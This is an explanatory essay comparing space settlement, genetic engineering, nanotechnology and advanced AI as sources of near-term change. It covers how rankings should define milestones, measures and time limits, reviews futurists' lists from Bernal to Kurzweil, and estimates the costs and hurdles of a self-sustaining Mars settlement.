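# Comparing Space Settlement, Genetic Engineering, Nanotechnology and Advanced AI as Sources of Large Near-Term Change

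## The four technologies and what a ranking must state

Futurists, economists and forecasters often discuss space settlement, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when they argue over which new technology will change the world most, and how soon. People have long compared the four, but there are few agreed rules for doing so. Writers often don't define what would count as each technology's arrival or as a large change, so two of them can rank the four in opposite orders even when they agree on the facts.

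Part of the trouble is that each technology's name covers both a weak form that people already use and a strong form that the large claims are about.

| Technology | Weak form | Strong form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space | Satellites | Self-sustaining settlement |
| Genetic engineering | Gene therapy | Inherited enhancement |
| Nanotechnology | New materials | Atomically precise manufacturing |
| AI | Present AI systems | Artificial general intelligence |

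### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of space technology is a large and growing business. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) recorded more launch traffic in 2025 than in any earlier year, and large commercial constellations accounted for much of the growth. ESA put the number of working satellites at about 15,800 in late 2026.

The strong form is a self-sustaining settlement, a community off Earth that could survive if supplies from Earth stopped. According to Time, Elon Musk has called this the goal of SpaceX since he founded the company in 2002. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, pointed out that supplies might stop because a war on Earth destroys the launch industry, the settlers declare independence, or a new government tires of the cost. He compared the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours the settlers would have.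 People in a larger group can share a habitat, an air system and an ironworks, so each person has less work to do as the group grows. In Salotti's calculation, the work per person drops below the time available at 110 people. He called this a rough estimate, and it covers only labour. A group of that size could still die out because of infertility, an accident or a feud.

Musk estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need at least one million people, which would take 40 to 100 years of flights (Fortune, 2017). That is about 9,000 times Salotti's estimate, because Salotti considered only bare survival, while Musk meant a whole civilisation. By February 2026 Musk was speaking of a "self-growing city" on the Moon in under ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). This is a different milestone from self-sufficiency,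 because a city can grow for decades on supplies from Earth.

Gene therapy changes DNA in some of a patient's body cells to treat a disease, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Inherited enhancement differs in two separate ways. First, the edit is heritable. According to the African Academy of Sciences' *A Consensus Study Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), this happens when scientists make the edit in eggs or sperm, in the cells that give rise to them, or in an early embryo, which is called germline editing. Second, the purpose is enhancement, which the glossary of the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) describes as improving a trait beyond a typical or normal level.

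In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of children whose DNA he had edited as embryos, a kind of change that can be inherited, but he was aiming at resistance to HIV and not at higher ability. The large claims about genetic engineering concern changes that are both inherited and meant to enhance, producing descendants who are healthier, longer-lived or cleverer than anyone now. Embryo selection, choosing among embryos by their DNA without altering it, might also produce such descendants. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies advised against allowing any editing for enhancement for the time being, and the account in Medical Xpress (2017) listed improving intelligence among the uses that were not possible at all at the time.

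The weak and strong forms of nanotechnology have little in common beyond their length scale. The weak form is materials and particles with structure measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre), which manufacturers make in bulk for coatings, electronics and drug delivery. The strong form, atomically precise manufacturing, means building products by guiding molecules into chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in the 1980s, and no one has built a factory that works this way.

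Present AI systems write software, translate and answer questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all mental work. How close present systems are to AGI depends heavily on how it is defined. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes a definition of AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. It also discusses "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Performing any intellectual task is a harder test than doing most professions, so a date that experts give for one doesn't apply to the other.

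### A ranking that mixes the forms

Suppose someone asks whether space technology or nanotechnology will have changed daily life more by 2035. If "space technology" means satellites and "nanotechnology" means atomically precise manufacturing, space technology clearly ranks higher, because satellites already carry navigation signals and internet traffic, while no one has built a molecular factory. If "space technology" means a self-sustaining settlement and "nanotechnology" means new materials, nanotechnology clearly ranks higher. The facts about both technologies are the same in each case, so the ranking depends on which technology the author considers in its less ambitious form.

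One sound way to compare the technologies is to consider the strong form of each. The economist Robin Hanson does this in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he compares the effects of "radical nanotechnology" and human-level machine intelligence on economic growth. The other sound way is to fix a date and compare whatever form each technology has reached by then. Satellites may then fairly be compared with AGI, because the date determines which forms are considered.

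### Transformative and general-purpose technologies

A transformative technology would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has used much the same comparison, but has included technologies that only have the potential for such effects. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most readers took the term too weakly, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to much smaller changes. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs everything else on his charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

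The standard for a general-purpose technology is lower. It must be used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions; the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among the examples. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, treated these three traits as measurable and observed that most technologies have each of them to some degree, so the label marks a difference of degree. In their comparison of electricity with information technology in the United States, the order depends on the measure. Electricity spread more quickly and more evenly across industries, but information technology improved much faster, with prices that fell at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had. It was also accompanied by a stronger surge of patents.

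A technology can also change the world without being general-purpose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish how broad a change is from how extreme it is. Electricity altered almost every part of life, while nuclear weapons permanently altered war and the relations between great powers but left most of the economy unchanged. They use this distinction to define three levels of AI, all involving practically irreversible change: narrowly transformative (comparable to nuclear weapons), transformative (comparable to electricity) and radically transformative (comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions). Only radically transformative AI meets the bar that Muehlhauser had in mind.

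Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also found no clear evidence that any technology has produced change on that top level by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done it, perhaps together with other social causes. Anyone who ranks single technologies against the industrial revolution therefore holds each to a standard that steam power may not have met on its own.

### Why Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects

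Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it fits any one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
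- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

He defined transformative AI by its effects because he was deciding where to give money, and wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. Whether a machine is conscious or thinks as people do has no direct bearing on that. He also thought that AI could remake society while lacking many human abilities. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up discovery enormously and still be useless at other work. A funder who watched only for AGI would miss it. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry likewise distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects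 on humanity, from AGI and superintelligence, which are defined by what a system can do.

Defining transformative AI by its effects makes its arrival hard to identify, because nobody can observe a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution until it is well under way. Two of Karnofsky's three detailed descriptions rely on abilities instead. The more serious problem for a ranking is that transformative AI has large effects by definition, so comparing it with "space settlement" automatically puts AI first. Defining all four technologies this way would leave only their dates and probabilities to compare. It is better to define each technology's arrival by what people or machines can then do and leave the size of the effects open, which means using the term AGI rather than transformative AI.

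### Five things to state

A ranking of the four technologies has a definite meaning only if its author states the milestone for each one, how to measure the size of the change, the time limit, whether the ranking accounts for probability, and how to divide credit when one technology helps another.

A milestone is a precisely described achievement that people can verify and date. "The arrival of electricity" is too vague to qualify, because someone who predicted it could have claimed success at any of several dates over 36 years. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and a large central power station opened in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Productivity began to rise only after 1915.

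How large a change a technology brings depends on the measure used. Electricity ranks far above nuclear weapons by economic output, but below them by the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Growth, experts' ratings of importance and the risk of catastrophe are all defensible measures for the four technologies here, and there is no reason to expect them to produce the same ranking.

The time limit is the date up to which effects count. In 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson named genetic engineering, artificial intelligence and space travel as the three most important technologies of the coming century. When he revised the list in 1999, in a passage that Beliefnet (2016) reprinted, he looked ahead only about half a century and removed both space travel and AI. He was disappointed with progress in both fields, but his verdict on space travel also depended on the shorter time limit. He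 thought space communication might matter within that half century but space travel would be irrelevant, although cheap space travel might still come before 2100.

Probability matters because an author can validly rank technologies by how much change they would cause if they arrived, or by how much change to expect after accounting for the chance of failure. Suppose one technology would have an effect of size 100 and has a 5 percent chance of arriving before the time limit, while another would have an effect of size 10 and has an 80 percent chance. The first leads by 100 to 10 if both arrive, but the second leads by 8 to 5 when each effect is multiplied by its probability.

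Credit is the hardest of the five to settle. Karnofsky expected that strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress in biology, energy and manufacturing, and under his detailed definition an AI that invents a world-changing technology is itself transformative. The invention might well be atomically precise manufacturing, which a nanotechnologist would credit to nanotechnology. Suppose it yields one unit of benefit a year, and AI brings its arrival forward from 2070 to 2050. If the ranking counts benefits until 2100, the total is 50 units. The world would lose 20 of those units without AI and all 50 without the manufacturing method. If each technology is credited with what the world would lose without it, the credits add up to 70 units, 20 more than the total benefit.

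### Where the dates and probabilities come from

Nobody can measure when a future technology will arrive, so rankings rely on human judgement. Karnofsky distrusted most surveys of AI researchers because he believed respondents mostly answered off the cuff and made little attempt to break the question into parts. Two ways of getting more careful judgements often come up when people compare technologies.

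A Delphi survey questions experts anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show the experts the group's answers and reasons and let them revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s, partly to stop senior or forceful members from swaying a panel.

A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the top scorers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Most of the tournament's questions concerned events no more than about a year away, so a superforecaster's record is much better evidence of skill at forecasting next year's election than at forecasting the date of a settlement on Mars.

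## Collecting the rankings that futurists have made

Futurists have published lists of world-changing technologies since at least the 1920s. Few lists give a milestone, a measure and a time limit, and many name several technologies without ranking them. Readers usually have to infer the measure from the author's reasons.

### Bernal's three enemies

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal sorted future technologies by the obstacle each would remove: the World (scarcity and the limits of one planet), the Flesh (the weakness of the body) or the Devil (human irrationality). To overcome the World, he expected chemists to design materials molecule by molecule and so end the age of metals. People would then build hollow globes in space, about ten miles across and made mostly from asteroid material, with 20,000 or 30,000 people living in each.

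Bernal proposed surgery and machinery against the Flesh. A person whose body had worn out would live on as a brain in a rigid cylinder, with an artificial blood supply and mechanical senses and limbs. He also considered changing inherited material, which biologists then called the germ plasm. He ranked this genetic engineering below machinery as a way to improve people because he thought it would be slow and could never go beyond what flesh and blood allow. His scheme includes no machines that think for themselves, and every mind in it starts as a human brain.

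How Bernal's technologies rank depends on the question. He was most confident about the material world, where he thought prediction was almost a matter of mathematics. But he wrote that people could leave the planet and remake their bodies only if they first mastered their own desires and confusions, which he considered the hardest task. The technologies also depend on one another. The new materials would make the globes possible, and Bernal pointed out that people with mechanical bodies would hardly need the globes because they would use so little air and food. He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance, but he set no date by which the forecast could be judged wrong.

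### Dyson's 1972 lecture

The physicist Freeman Dyson went back to Bernal's book in a lecture at Birkbeck College in London. Dyson (1972), in *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, argued that the Moon landings had done little to make Bernal's vision more plausible, whereas molecular biology had changed the outlook decisively. He expected three technologies to grow out of it:

- "Genetic surgery" would replace harmful genes in human sperm or eggs.
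- Biological engineering would produce new organisms for human purposes.
- Self-reproducing machinery would imitate living cells in metal, with a computer program in place of DNA and a miniature factory in place of proteins.

Dyson believed that genetic surgery would play an important part, but he saw strong arguments for a hundred-year moratorium because the genes in a human cell interact in complicated ways. He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos 46 years later.

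Dyson had higher hopes for the other two. Biological engineering would begin in closed tanks, with microbes that refine oil or purify sewage. Designed organisms would later mine the oceans and clean up waste in the open, and in the last stage they would let people settle in space. Dyson thought comets a better home than planets because he estimated that their combined surface was at least a thousand times Earth's, and because they hold water, carbon and nitrogen and lack only warmth and air. He proposed to supply both with trees whose leaves would have a redesigned skin that lets in sunlight, holds in water and loses very little heat. The trees would send oxygen down to their roots, where people would live.

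Self-reproducing machines would start from a single "egg" that could multiply into an industrial complex of any size. Dyson expected people to restrict these machines on Earth to protect the landscape, but to use them freely on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids.

In this lecture, space settlement is a product of the other technologies, so it does not compete with them in a ranking. An author who credits each technology with what the world would lose without it must credit biological engineering with all settlement of comets. The self-reproducing machine is also hard to assign to any one of the four technologies because it combines automatic control, miniature manufacturing and space industry.

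The lecture contains one forecast that can now be checked. Dyson compared the Apollo rocket to the airships of the 1930s, which were huge, costly and fragile, and he expected the equivalent of a Boeing 747 to carry people into space at a reasonable price within about fifty years, or by about 2022. Reusable rockets have made launches much cheaper, but a private seat to orbit still costs tens of millions of dollars. Dyson warned that his grounds for the forecast were not much firmer than Bernal's were in 1929.

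### Why Dyson changed his list

In 1999 Dyson dropped AI and space travel from his 1985 list, kept genetic engineering and added solar energy and the internet. In the passage that Beliefnet reprinted, he judged the old candidates largely by their recent progress. He wrote that cosmonauts were struggling to survive on the Mir space station and that robots were no smarter than they had been fourteen years before. Genetic engineering had moved faster than he expected. Dolly, the cloned sheep, impressed him less than the finding that yeast, fruit flies, mice and humans share the same basic patterns of genetic control, so that experiments on simple organisms can teach biologists how human babies grow.

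He added the internet because it had come to dominate modern life and he had not foreseen it. Solar energy was a less obvious choice, and he admitted he might be wrong about it.

The criterion changed along with the time limit. In 1999 Dyson was looking for technologies that could narrow the gap between rich and poor and preserve the Earth within about half a century. MIT Technology Review's *Revolutionary Visions* (1999) describes how his three choices would work together in a poor village: cheap solar power would supply electricity, satellites would connect the village to the internet, and engineered trees would turn as much as 10 percent of the energy in sunlight into liquid fuel. A settlement on Mars would do nothing for such a village by 2050, so space travel would have failed this test even if its engineers had been making excellent progress.

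Dyson had another reason for placing computing low. When Dyson was 74, Stewart Brand interviewed him for Wired and asked about the "technological singularity", the idea that accelerating technology will soon change everything beyond prediction. Dyson rejected the idea and compared computing to a city's subway, which becomes far more useful as the first lines open but gains little from later ones. Chips were getting cheaper, he said, but what people could do with them was not growing as fast. He also recalled a 1950s study of what would happen if electricity were free. It found an effect of only about 5 percent of national output, because using electricity costs far more than making it. He was as doubtful about nanotechnology. He said biotechnology had moved so fast that it made nanotechnology "old hat", and he expected that any very small machines would probably come from biology.

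Dyson's decision to remove AI looks like a clear mistake in 2026. Little more than half of his fifty years has passed, and people all over the world already use AI. He had taken fourteen slow years as evidence about the next fifty. In his comparison with electricity, he also assumed that computing power would remain an aid to human work, so the comparison is of little use for judging machines that can do the work themselves.

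He did hedge, writing that AI was tied to the growth of the internet and would appear there as an intelligence too dispersed for people to understand in detail. This was partly right. Developers trained today's language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, but individual companies run the models in their own data centres.

His decision to leave out space travel has held up better. Apart from small crews on space stations, nobody lives off Earth, and Musk himself estimates that a self-sustaining city on Mars is decades away. Still, space technology short of settlement turned out to matter for Dyson's other choices. He was counting on Teledesic, a planned satellite network, to bring the internet to remote villages, but it never began commercial service. SpaceX's Starlink now provides that access, and it depends on the cheap launches that Dyson had described as possible but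 uncertain.

In *Imagining the Future*, a 1999 review in Issues in Science and Technology, the political theorist Langdon Winner faulted Dyson for ignoring the institutions that decide how people use a technology. Large energy firms had strongly influenced the choices in solar power, and chemical and drug companies largely controlled biotechnology. Winner doubted that these firms would deliver the egalitarian villages Dyson imagined. His objection applies to both of Dyson's lists, and it counts most against a criterion like social justice, because a technology can arrive on time without helping the poor.

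### Joy's test of self-replication

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, chose the technologies on his list because he feared them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, such as engineered germs and robots, could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also thought individuals or small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

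Joy did not rank genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, though robots had unsettled him most. He already knew that genetics and nanotechnology were giving people the power to remake the world, but he was surprised when a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that intelligent robots might come soon. Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving around 2010. Progress in electronics built from single molecules changed his mind, and he came to expect that machines would be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000.

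Space settlement doesn't belong on the list by Joy's criterion, because a rocket cannot copy itself. AI meets the criterion only in part. Anyone can copy a model that its developer has released, but training the most capable systems takes vast data centres, whereas Joy feared technologies that don't need large facilities.

### Kurzweil's sequence

Kurzweil used the same three technologies and did put them in order. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) described overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a term he used mainly for AI at or above the human level. Genetics came first because biologists had already begun to read and change the information in living cells. He expected nanotechnology to overtake biotechnology and mature in the 2020s, because engineers who understood how cells work could build something far better from materials stronger than the proteins life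 is made of. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and considered it the most powerful of the three, because he thought intelligence could find a way past almost any other limit.

His list therefore runs from the earliest and weakest technology to the latest and most powerful. His reasoning resembles Bernal's view that flesh and blood impose a limit that machinery does not. It contradicts Dyson, who thought biology would produce the small machines before engineers did.

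Kurzweil kept the date of 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) but moved AI from the end of the sequence to the front. He expected AI to speed up medicine and drug discovery during the 2020s, and medical nanorobots to arrive in the 2030s. Because he treated AI as the cause of progress in the other two technologies, it is harder to divide credit among the three.

### The Edge question of 2009

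In 2009 the website Edge asked scientists and writers, in *What Will Change Everything?*, which game-changing scientific developments they expected to live to see. The time limit therefore varied from person to person. Dyson was 85, while another respondent, David Dalrymple, was still a student.

Edge's *Our Dog Will Become Our Cat* (2009) reported 151 responses. Most people gave a single answer, so the collection can show how often a technology came up but not how anyone would have ranked the four technologies. The blog post *Edge.org answers overwhelmingly transhumanist* (2009) reported that a number of leading thinkers had converged on biotechnology. The list of titles compiled by the bookseller Ptak (2009) supports that impression. Roughly ten titles concern genes, embryos or engineered organisms. Only three explicitly name artificial intelligence, superintelligence or robots, although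 a few others hint at them. One names molecular manufacturing. Several mention space, but most of those are about finding life elsewhere; Dalrymple's "Escaping the Gravity Well" is the plainest title about leaving Earth. Titles are only a rough guide to the essays, so only the large gap between biology and the other fields is informative.

Some answers were about biology. According to Live Science's *Breakthroughs That Will Change Everything*, Juan Enriquez, who ran a biotechnology company, predicted that many of our grandchildren would probably engineer themselves into a new species. Xconomy's *What Will Change Everything?* reported that the genome scientist Craig Venter imagined creating life from synthetic materials.

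Dyson himself chose "radiotelepathy", which was not on his earlier lists. As Begley describes it in *crystal ball time*, microwave transmitters inside the brain would pass thoughts and feelings directly from one person to another. Bernal had proposed much the same thing eighty years before, suggesting that people might link their brains by wire or radio.

### Rees, Musk and Karnofsky

The astronomer Martin Rees ranks technologies mainly by how badly they could go wrong. In *On the Future* (2018) he treated biotechnology as a more pressing danger than AI, because the equipment is small and widely available and no government can police every laboratory. He feared both accidents and deliberate attacks. AI mattered more to him over the long run, since he thought electronic minds might eventually surpass human ones and spread beyond Earth. He expected a few adventurers to settle on Mars but called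 mass emigration a dangerous delusion, because dealing with climate change would be far easier than making Mars habitable. His ranking therefore puts biotechnology first for the next few decades and AI first after that.

Musk has said in interviews that as a student he identified five fields he thought would most affect the future of humanity: the internet, sustainable energy, the spread of life to other planets, AI and the rewriting of human genetics. The list includes all the technologies compared here except nanotechnology. He counts both good and bad effects, and has repeatedly warned about the dangers of AI. He includes space because a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere could carry on if a catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth. Such a settlement might rank high by this criterion even if it added almost nothing to the economy for a century.

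In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and he considered AI one of very few fields that could change the world so much so soon. As a funder, he then asked how many others were working on the risks and whether more money would help. Both answers also favoured AI, because few people worked on its risks at the time.

Karnofsky's argument comes closer than the other lists to including everything a ranking needs, since it has a definition, a probability and a time limit. But part of it concerns funding, and that part can't be used to rank technologies. If a hundred foundations had already been funding work on AI risk, Karnofsky would have had less reason to fund more of it, but AI might have affected the world just as much.

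### How far profession predicts the order

| Author | Date | Technologies and order | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernal | 1929 | New materials, then space colonies; mechanical bodies above genetic change | Power over scarcity, the body and irrationality |
| Dyson | 1972 | Biological engineering and self-reproducing machines, leading to space settlement | Power over the same three obstacles |
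| Dyson | 1985 | Genetic engineering, AI, space travel (no order) | Importance in the coming century |
| Musk | 1990s, from memory | Internet, sustainable energy, space, AI, genetics (no order) | Effect on humanity's future, good or bad |
| Dyson | 1999 | Solar energy, genetic engineering, internet (no order) | Help for the poor and the Earth within 50 years |
| Joy | 2000 | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics (no order) | Self-replication and use by small groups |
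| Kurzweil | 2005 | Genetics, then nanotechnology, then AI | Power to exceed the limits of biology |
| Edge respondents | 2009 | Biotechnology most often among the four | Change expected within a lifetime |
| Karnofsky | 2016 | AI first | Size of effect, neglect by others, chance to help |
| Rees | 2018 | Biotechnology first for now, AI later | Danger, then long-run effect |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | AI first, speeding up biotechnology and nanotechnology | Power to exceed the limits of biology |

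If futurists simply promoted their own fields, a reader could discount each list accordingly. Bernal and Kurzweil are consistent with this. Bernal studied the structure of matter with X-rays and began his forecast with materials designed by structure, and Kurzweil built his career on machines that recognise patterns.

Dyson is a poor fit for the idea that futurists favour their own fields. *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists* (McCray, 2015) reports that he helped to design Project Orion, a spaceship to be propelled by nuclear explosions, and that he was a neighbour and friend of the space-colony advocate Gerard O'Neill. He became president of the Space Studies Institute in 1991, according to the encyclopedia entry *Freeman John Dyson*. Yet in 1999 he called space travel a joke in the short run. Rees, an astronomer, also puts little hope in space settlement. Joy did name his own industry, but as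 a threat, which was unlikely to help him sell computers.

The Edge answers allow a slightly broader test of whether profession predicts which technology someone names. About half of the titles on genes and engineered life came from biologists or people in the biotechnology business, but profession predicted little about the other technologies. The three titles that plainly name AI or robots came from a philosopher and from psychologists. Rodney Brooks, one of the world's best-known roboticists, wrote about life on Mars. Drexler's title, "Knowledge Spreading", did not mention molecular manufacturing, which he had made famous.

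Investments are harder to judge, because people may invest in a field they already believe in or come to believe in it after investing. Musk went on to found or help found companies in four of his five fields, all except genetics. If he really drew up the list as a student, it explains the companies. But he told the story after he had started several of them, and people tend to remember such things as neater than they were. The order is clearer for Karnofsky, who joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, nine years after he had argued for giving AI priority.

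The year in which someone wrote is at least as informative as their profession. Dyson added the internet during the internet boom and dropped AI after a long disappointing stretch for the field. The Edge respondents favoured biology a few years after scientists finished sequencing the human genome, when AI was getting much less attention. Karnofsky put AI first after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, and Kurzweil moved it to the front of his sequence after language models became famous. Eleven lists are too few to prove a pattern, and Dyson did not always follow the mood of the time. In 1972 he wrote that young people considered space irrelevant, yet he went on to propose settling the comets.

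## Setting a milestone and a date for space settlement

Bernal imagined people living in globes in open space, Dyson imagined them on comets, and Musk wants a city on Mars. A single date for "space settlement" would not fit all three. Plans and forecasts mostly refer to five achievements, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

- a crewed Moon base
- a crewed landing on Mars
- the first birth away from Earth
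- a settlement that pays its way by selling enough to cover its imports
- a self-sustaining settlement

The milestones could come in a different order. A woman might give birth on the Moon before anyone lands on Mars, and a town might be able to feed and repair itself before it ever makes a profit.

### Which step would count as a large change

Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and crews have lived on the International Space Station without a break since 2000. Neither changed much about how people on Earth live. The nearest precedent for a Moon base is Antarctica, where governments have staffed research stations for decades. About a thousand people stay through each winter, and almost everything they eat and use arrives by ship or plane. The stations do valuable science but have no visible effect on world output. A landing on Mars would be famous, but its backers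 could stop after a few flights, as the United States did with Apollo. A birth off Earth would answer an important medical question but would change few lives.

A settlement that covers its costs could grow without a sponsor, but it would have to grow a great deal to matter. A mining town that earned $1 billion a year would add less than a thousandth of one percent to world output. A self-sustaining settlement could matter even if it stayed small, because it would provide the insurance against catastrophe that Musk wants. Self-sufficiency is therefore the right milestone to compare with AGI or atomically precise manufacturing.

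Self-sufficiency is hard to check. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's board will give Musk a billion shares if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people, but a colony that size could still depend on supplies from Earth. Octagon AI describes a contract on the prediction market Kalshi that requires only ten self-sufficient people living on Mars for one Earth year before 2050, a condition that ten people living on stored supplies might meet.

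A stricter test could require a Mars settlement to go without cargo for five launch windows in a row without its population falling. Ships can leave for Mars about every 26 months, when the planets line up, so the settlement would have to live on its own for almost eleven years. Many pumps, filters and computers would wear out in that time.

### O'Neill's colonies and the routes to large effects

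The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill developed the best-known plan for gaining new land and energy in space. In *The Colonization of Space*, a 1974 article in Physics Today, he proposed huge rotating cylinders with people living on the inner surface. The rotation would simulate gravity, and mirrors would bring in sunlight. The smallest cylinder would be one kilometre long and hold 10,000 people, and O'Neill thought it could be ready by 1988. The largest would be 32 kilometres long and hold up to 20 million, and he thought it might follow by 2008.

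He estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion in 1972 dollars, close to the cost of Apollo. He kept the estimate that low by planning to get about 98 percent of the material from the Moon, where an electromagnetic launcher, later called a mass driver, would throw it into space. He later proposed that the colonists earn their living by building satellites that collect solar energy and beam it to Earth.

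Nobody has built even the smallest cylinder. O'Neill relied on the Space Shuttle to make launches cheap, but it never did. He also underestimated the shielding needed. His first colony design had a mass of about 500,000 tonnes, or 50 tonnes per person. A 1975 NASA summer study designed a ring for the same number of people with about 10 million tonnes of radiation shielding, or 1,000 tonnes per person.

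Parts of the plan have returned in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for investors, which describes a mass driver that the company intends to build on the Moon. SpaceX also wants to collect solar energy in orbit, where it estimates that panels can generate more than five times as much per unit of area as on the ground. It would use the energy there, in satellites that run AI, and it expects to launch the first of them as early as 2028. These satellites need no residents, so if they succeed, the energy should be credited mainly to launch and satellite technology rather than to settlement.

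New land is a weaker reason to settle space than it sounds. Mars has about as much surface area as all of Earth's continents, but Earth still has plenty of empty land in places like Siberia and the Sahara, where the air is breathable.

A settlement could also matter by keeping humanity alive after a disaster on Earth, which SpaceX also gives in the filing as a reason to settle other worlds. This works only if the settlement can survive without Earth and the disaster doesn't spread beyond Earth. A base that needed a delivery every two years would outlast people on Earth only briefly.

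Expansion over very long periods has by far the largest possible effect. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our local group of galaxy clusters loses about 100 trillion potential human lives. He concluded that safety matters more than speed because the resources will last for billions of years. By his calculation, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, it hardly matters whether a settlement begins in 2060 or 2160, provided that humanity survives. A ranking that includes only effects before 2100 omits almost all of this value.

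### What a settlement needs, in numbers

Space launch has become much cheaper. NASA engineer Harry Jones collected figures for older rockets in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018), and SpaceX's filing gives a target for Starship, its largest rocket.

| Launcher | Cost per kilogram to low Earth orbit |
| --- | --- |
| Average, 1970 to 2000 | $18,500 |
| Space Shuttle | $54,500 |
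| Falcon 9 | $2,700 |
| Starship (target) | $185 or less |

The Falcon 9 figure somewhat understates the cost per kilogram, because Jones divided an advertised price of $62 million by the 22,800 kilograms that the rocket can lift when SpaceX recovers none of it. The Starship figure is only a goal. SpaceX wants to cut the historical average by at least 99 percent, which would mean about $18.5 million for a launch carrying 100 tonnes.

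Reaching Mars costs much more, because a Starship must refuel in orbit before it leaves. Suppose that each ship lands 100 tonnes on Mars and needs ten other flights to bring up its fuel. Delivering one cargo then takes eleven launches and costs about $2,000 per kilogram, even at SpaceX's target. If each settler needs 10 tonnes of housing, machines and supplies, transport costs about $20 million per settler, or $20 trillion for a million people. At Falcon 9 prices, the total would be about $300 trillion, more than twice the world's yearly output. Ten tonnes may well be too little, since the space station has about 60 tonnes for each of its seven crew members.

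The total mass is also a problem. Under the same assumptions, SpaceX would have to lift 110 million tonnes into orbit. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. Its plan for AI satellites calls for launching roughly a million tonnes a year, and at that rate the Mars city would take 110 years.

Settlers must also recycle nearly everything. Equipment on the space station recovers about 98 percent of the crew's water, but almost all the food comes from Earth. An astronaut uses about 1.8 kilograms of packaged food a day. Sending that much food to Mars for every day of the year would cost $1.3 million per person at $2,000 per kilogram, so a large settlement has to farm.

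The best-known attempt to do this in a sealed building was Biosphere 2 in Arizona, where eight people lived on about 1.3 hectares from 1991 to 1993. They grew most of their food but were often hungry. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, so after 16 months the managers had to pump in more. At the same area per person, a million settlers would need about 1,600 square kilometres under pressurised cover, roughly the size of Greater London.

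Radiation limits how settlers could live. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a day on the way to Mars and 0.64 a day on the surface. NASA allows an astronaut 600 millisieverts over a career. A six-month flight would use up more than half of that, and about 14 months on the open surface would use up the rest. Covering the houses with a few metres of soil would solve most of the problem, but settlers would then live largely underground.

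Reproduction is harder to plan for because so little is known. Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity and the Moon 17 percent. No mammal has conceived and given birth in space. Japanese researchers grew mouse embryos on the space station for four days, until just before they would attach to the womb, but did so in weightlessness. The longest human stay in partial gravity is the three days that two Apollo 17 astronauts spent on the Moon. Children might grow up healthy on Mars, or their bones and hearts might never develop properly. If children can't grow up healthy there, a settlement will always depend on immigrants.

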